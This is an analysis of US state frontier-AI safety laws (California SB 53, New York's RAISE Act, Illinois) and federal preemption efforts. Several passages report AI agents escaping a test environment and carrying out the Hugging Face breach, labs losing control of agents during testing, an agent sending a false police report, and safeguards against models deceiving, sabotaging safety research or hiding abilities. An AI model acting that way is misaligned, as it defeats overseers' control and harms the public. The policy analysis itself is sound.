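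### Crossing a threshold and releasing anyway

A hypothetical company earns $2 billion a year and has spent $600 million on computing to train a new model. Under its framework, if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, the company will not release it until outside experts have spent four weeks trying and failing to defeat its safeguards. The new model crosses that threshold. But a rival is about to launch something similar, and the company expects to lose $10 million for every week it waits, so it releases the model at once.

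By the day of release, the company must publish a summary of its test results and of what it did to follow its framework. An honest summary would show that the company broke its own rule, and the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. Falsely claiming that the experts had finished would be a second violation, because it would misstate the company's compliance. Two maximum fines would total $2 million, far less than the $40 million that a four-week delay would have cost.

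SB 1047 would have required companies to follow their protocols as written, so a company that made the same decision to break its rule could have been fined up to $60 million. It would have expected to lose money unless its chance of escaping the fine was better than one in three.

The company could also avoid a violation by rewriting its framework before the release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so customers might be using the model for weeks before the public saw the rule that allowed its release. Or the company could have promised only to "consider" outside testing in its original framework, which would have made that commitment almost impossible to break.

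Someone also has to discover the violation, perhaps with an employee's help. But SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to outside evaluators, so it does little for an employee whose company objects to a conversation with METR, as Tomek Korbak says OpenAI did.

### A reason to promise less

SB 53 holds companies to the promises they make, which gives them a reason to make fewer. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but Gallagher points out that the compliance framework Anthropic published just before the law took effect defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic left its detailed promises, which then included a promise to pause, in a separate voluntary policy. Gallagher expects companies that write their own rules to converge on the weakest ones. Audits alone wouldn't prevent this, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its undemanding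 framework.

The law gives companies an incentive to avoid making promises, but probably not a very strong one. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company would bring in enough to cover the maximum fine in less than half an hour. A fine that small does little to deter a company from breaking a promise or from making one. OpenAI, for example, still put a plain promise about risky releases in its compliance framework.

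A developer's strongest promises may end up in court even if it puts them in a voluntary document. SB 53 forbids developers to mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make the claim. It also defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing such risks. Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to fit that definition, so a court might not let the company choose which of its promises the law covers.

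Gallagher also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and regards the law's lack of prescriptions as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but not to let companies write vague promises. SB 1047's rule about objective wording would have become outdated much more slowly than a list of tests.

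### The first year

Companies post their frameworks on their own websites and don't need the state's approval. Incident reports go through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't tell how many companies have reported incidents.

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that it did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that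 OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had indicated, and its Safety Advisory Group had concluded, that this model could not, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

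The Midas Project seems to have the better case. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI could also have clarified the rule before the release instead of in the documents that came with it. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. Still, a court might hesitate to fine a company for a plausible reading of its own vague rule. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

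OpenAI's defense became harder to use in July because the models behind the Hugging Face breach reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts suggested that the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which it had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified.

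Gallagher raised a different concern about Google. On 12 February, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, then added that it had run further tests. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model. If so, Google may have published the report a week late, because SB 53 requires it by the time the model is released.

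None of these allegations has led to a reported fine. The first publicly known official action followed the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California's laws.

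### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. It does not name SB 53. A later passage, quoted in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026), describes the case as an action to enforce "California's consumer protection laws" and end the nuisance.

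The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

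SB 53 could still matter to the case because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful business practice. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. The state probably chose the older laws because they offer stronger remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint also asks for civil penalties.

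OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

Four advocacy groups had already sued more companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It cites incidents such as an AI agent sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the groups too relied on the older law.

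The state's suit concerns development and testing, which SB 53 barely restrains. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop testing certain models until it could contain them, California would have a scaling condition for one company, though it would come from a court after an accident rather than from a rule written beforehand. That would be better evidence against the loss view than anything SB 53 has produced. But the case has just begun, and OpenAI may settle or win.

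A ruling could also affect how companies run evaluations. In its complaint, the state criticizes OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards from models during experiments. Testers often need to do this to find out what a model can do, and the EU's code encourages the practice. The state's stronger point is that OpenAI removed the safeguards in an environment its models could escape from. An order requiring better containment would make tests safer, but if the court required companies to keep safeguards on, the tests would be much less informative.

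By the end of 2025, California had passed SB 53, but the law had not taken effect. It now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the state can fine those that don't. As of December 2026, nobody has reported a fine under the law. The law doesn't require independent testing or give the state access to models, and each company decides whether its framework includes a scaling condition. The state's strongest action against a frontier developer relies mainly on laws that weren't written for AI.

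## New York's law and the federal attempt to override the states

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (short for Responsible AI Safety and Education) on 19 December 2025, it included a ban on releasing dangerous models. California's governor had vetoed such a ban. New York legislators had already agreed to replace the act with something closer to California's SB 53. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and by the following summer members of both parties in Congress were proposing to override them.

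### The ban that New York signed and repealed

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human involvement. The ban also covered most of the developer's own uses of a model, as did the one in California's vetoed SB 1047.

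The table compares that bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amending bill the Senate took up in 2026.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 and signed in December | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
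| Release | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a summary of risk assessments due by the release date |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of the results |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including thefts and loss of control that show an increased risk | Within 72 hours, mostly for events that have already hurt people; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
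| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million; a court could also order a company to stop | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The amendments repeal the whole June text, and the replacement contains no ban on release. Earlier drafts also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators dropped both before passing the bill in June.

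In December, Hochul signed the June text, which did not yet include the agreed revisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Read literally, that text took effect on 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, so New York seems to have had a scaling condition in force for eight days. This made no practical difference, because every developer knew that the ban was about to be removed.

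Hochul made her signature conditional on the changes, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That objection covers the ban but does not single it out. Technology companies had been lobbying against the bill, while its sponsors wanted stronger guardrails, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, put the companies' spending in the millions in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

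The Reason Foundation had made a more pointed version of Hochul's objection in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, complaining that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. The term was vague, and a developer could not have known in advance exactly where the limit was. But the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, and judges decide whether people have behaved reasonably in ordinary negligence cases. The amendments also created a state office that can write regulations, so legislators could have answered the complaint about vagueness by keeping the ban and telling that office to define an unreasonable risk.

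The amended law lets the attorney general seek only a fine, and the loss of court orders may matter as much as the loss of the ban. The invented company from the California example would lose $40 million by delaying its release for four weeks, so even New York's original $10 million fine for a first violation would not have made the delay worthwhile. Under the original version, however, a judge could have ordered the company to withdraw the model.

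### What New York adds to California's law

New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California normally gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when a company has good reason to believe one has happened, so it can't delay its report until it finishes an internal investigation. However, New York's amended definition of an incident is almost the same as California's, so it has the same gap for stolen model weights.

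The more important addition is the new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large AI developers must pay the office's running costs, so it will not depend entirely on the state budget. It can require companies to report or publish more than the law now lists. From 2028, it must also produce a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents, from which outsiders would learn more than they now do from California's confidential reports. But the law does not give the office access to models or require it to test them.

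In New York, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one. New York can therefore penalize a developer for releasing a model without filing the statement, but it can penalize the release of a model that failed a safety test only if the developer's own framework forbids that release.

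### Illinois requires audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026 and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks compliance, so the audit could catch a company that ignores its own framework but not one whose framework is weak.

The framework and audit duties also do not begin until 1 January 2028, a year after the whistleblower protections and a requirement to file information with the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

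Virginia considered going further by licensing the organizations that would do such audits. It instead enacted SB 384, which requires a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### From a moratorium to a task force

The first federal attempt to override state AI laws came in a 2025 budget bill, which proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that restricted AI. Negotiators tried shortening it to five years, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were still circulating new preemption language by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

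In December 2025, Trump tried to do something similar without Congress, through an executive order. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on the grounds that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The Justice Department then set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state laws that conflict with the policy. One of its main arguments is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

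The order does not cancel any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department refers a law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court has to agree to block the law. Commerce was supposed to publish its list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

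The administration's first case came in April, when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order had mentioned. A judge soon paused enforcement at the request of xAI, Colorado and the Justice Department because Colorado's legislators might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado had repealed the law by July, but the administration was still citing it that month in a new proposal against state AI laws, according to Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

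The Colorado case shows that a federal lawsuit can add to the pressure on a state even without a ruling. It also suggests that the administration cares more about what it sees as left-wing bias in AI than about safety frameworks. Frontier laws are therefore a less likely target than the order's wording implies, although the interstate commerce argument could apply to them too.

### What the courts have decided

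Two courts have refused to block state AI laws while xAI's challenges continue. Neither law concerns catastrophic risk.

In March 2026, a federal judge let California keep enforcing a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The judge found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted. This ruling is the more useful one for states with frontier laws, because those laws also largely require developers to publish information. But the decision was only preliminary, and a company with more specific evidence might do better.

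In September, another federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The Justice Department had supported xAI in that case too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and would not suffer irreparable harm. Those reasons have little bearing on whether a state may regulate frontier models. xAI has appealed this ruling as well.

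### The bills that would replace the state laws

Congress could override the states much more reliably than the task force can. The most detailed attempt is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would still let them enforce general laws and rules about how people sell or use AI.

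The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave California's training-data law and part of its watermarking law as examples of what the draft would override. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum thought those laws would probably be affected most.

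In return, the draft would turn much of what those laws require into federal law. Some of its rules are tougher:

- Large developers would need an audit every six months, and the auditor would judge whether their safeguards were adequate as well as whether they had complied.
- A company would have to report some incidents before anyone was hurt.
- Each day of a violation would count separately, with a fine of up to $1 million a day.

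A single breach lasting four weeks could therefore cost up to $28 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York, unless a court also counted each day separately under New York's law. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the federal fines might be lower than the states' in other cases, because the state laws do not clearly cap the total for one day. The draft would also give companies 15 days to report most incidents and leave out cases in which a model deceives its developer.

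On 16 June, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

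Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had criticized the June draft but praised the new bill's narrower preemption and strong audit rules in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The bill's coverage would depend partly on how much companies spend on AI research and development, which could close the gap left by the states' revenue threshold.

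But narrower preemption may not protect the frontier laws. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the bill would set one national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Narrower preemption may do more to protect state laws on chatbots or training data. The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action.

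### One national rule or several state ones?

The administration's argument about 50 sets of rules is weak for frontier AI. Only three states have frontier AI laws, and the laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine says they have created a de facto national standard. The argument is even weaker for start-ups, since most of the duties apply only to very large companies. Levi and colleagues still see an emerging patchwork, and companies will have to track different reporting deadlines and audit rules, but the extra cost should be small for firms this large.

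Other arguments for a national law are stronger. The federal government has classified information about threats, can test models with the help of its intelligence agencies, and could stop a release everywhere in the country. No state can do all of this. The present arrangement also raises a democratic objection. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so developers will probably follow those states' rules everywhere, even though voters in the other 47 states had no say in them.

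The main argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. If Congress had overridden the states in 2025, large American developers would have had no domestic legal duty to publish a safety framework, and Congress would have had fewer working examples to copy. The June draft took most of its structure from the state laws. New York's new office can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict.

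Congress might strengthen the program by replacing the state laws with the June draft's audits and fines, but a moratorium with no federal duties would remove most of what the program has gained in American law since 2025.

### After the election

The Democratic victory in November made a moratorium of that kind very unlikely, but it did not rule out preemption, because Trahan and several other Democrats support it as part of a federal safety law. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably build on their own framework, not necessarily on Trahan's deal with Obernolte. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the new Congress won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

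The deadlock helps the states. Democrats can block a bill that overrides state laws and offers too little in return, and Trump can veto a federal safety law that leaves the state laws alone. If neither side gives way, the state laws remain. The greatest threat to them is a compromise that both parties like, such as the September draft by senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune.

States would keep some power even if the June draft became law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. California's suit over the Hugging Face breach also relies on general laws. The draft would leave such laws in place, so states could continue their most active form of enforcement.

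By the end of 2025, Hochul had signed New York's ban on releasing dangerous models, but she and the legislature had already agreed to replace it. The federal campaign against state AI laws had just begun. As of December 2026, three states have frontier laws, though only California's is in force. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. No court has blocked any of the three, and the election has made it harder to override them without a federal replacement. The move to the states is therefore fairly secure for the next year or two, but the state laws consist mostly of publication requirements and modest fines. None of them sets its own condition for when a company must hold back a model.
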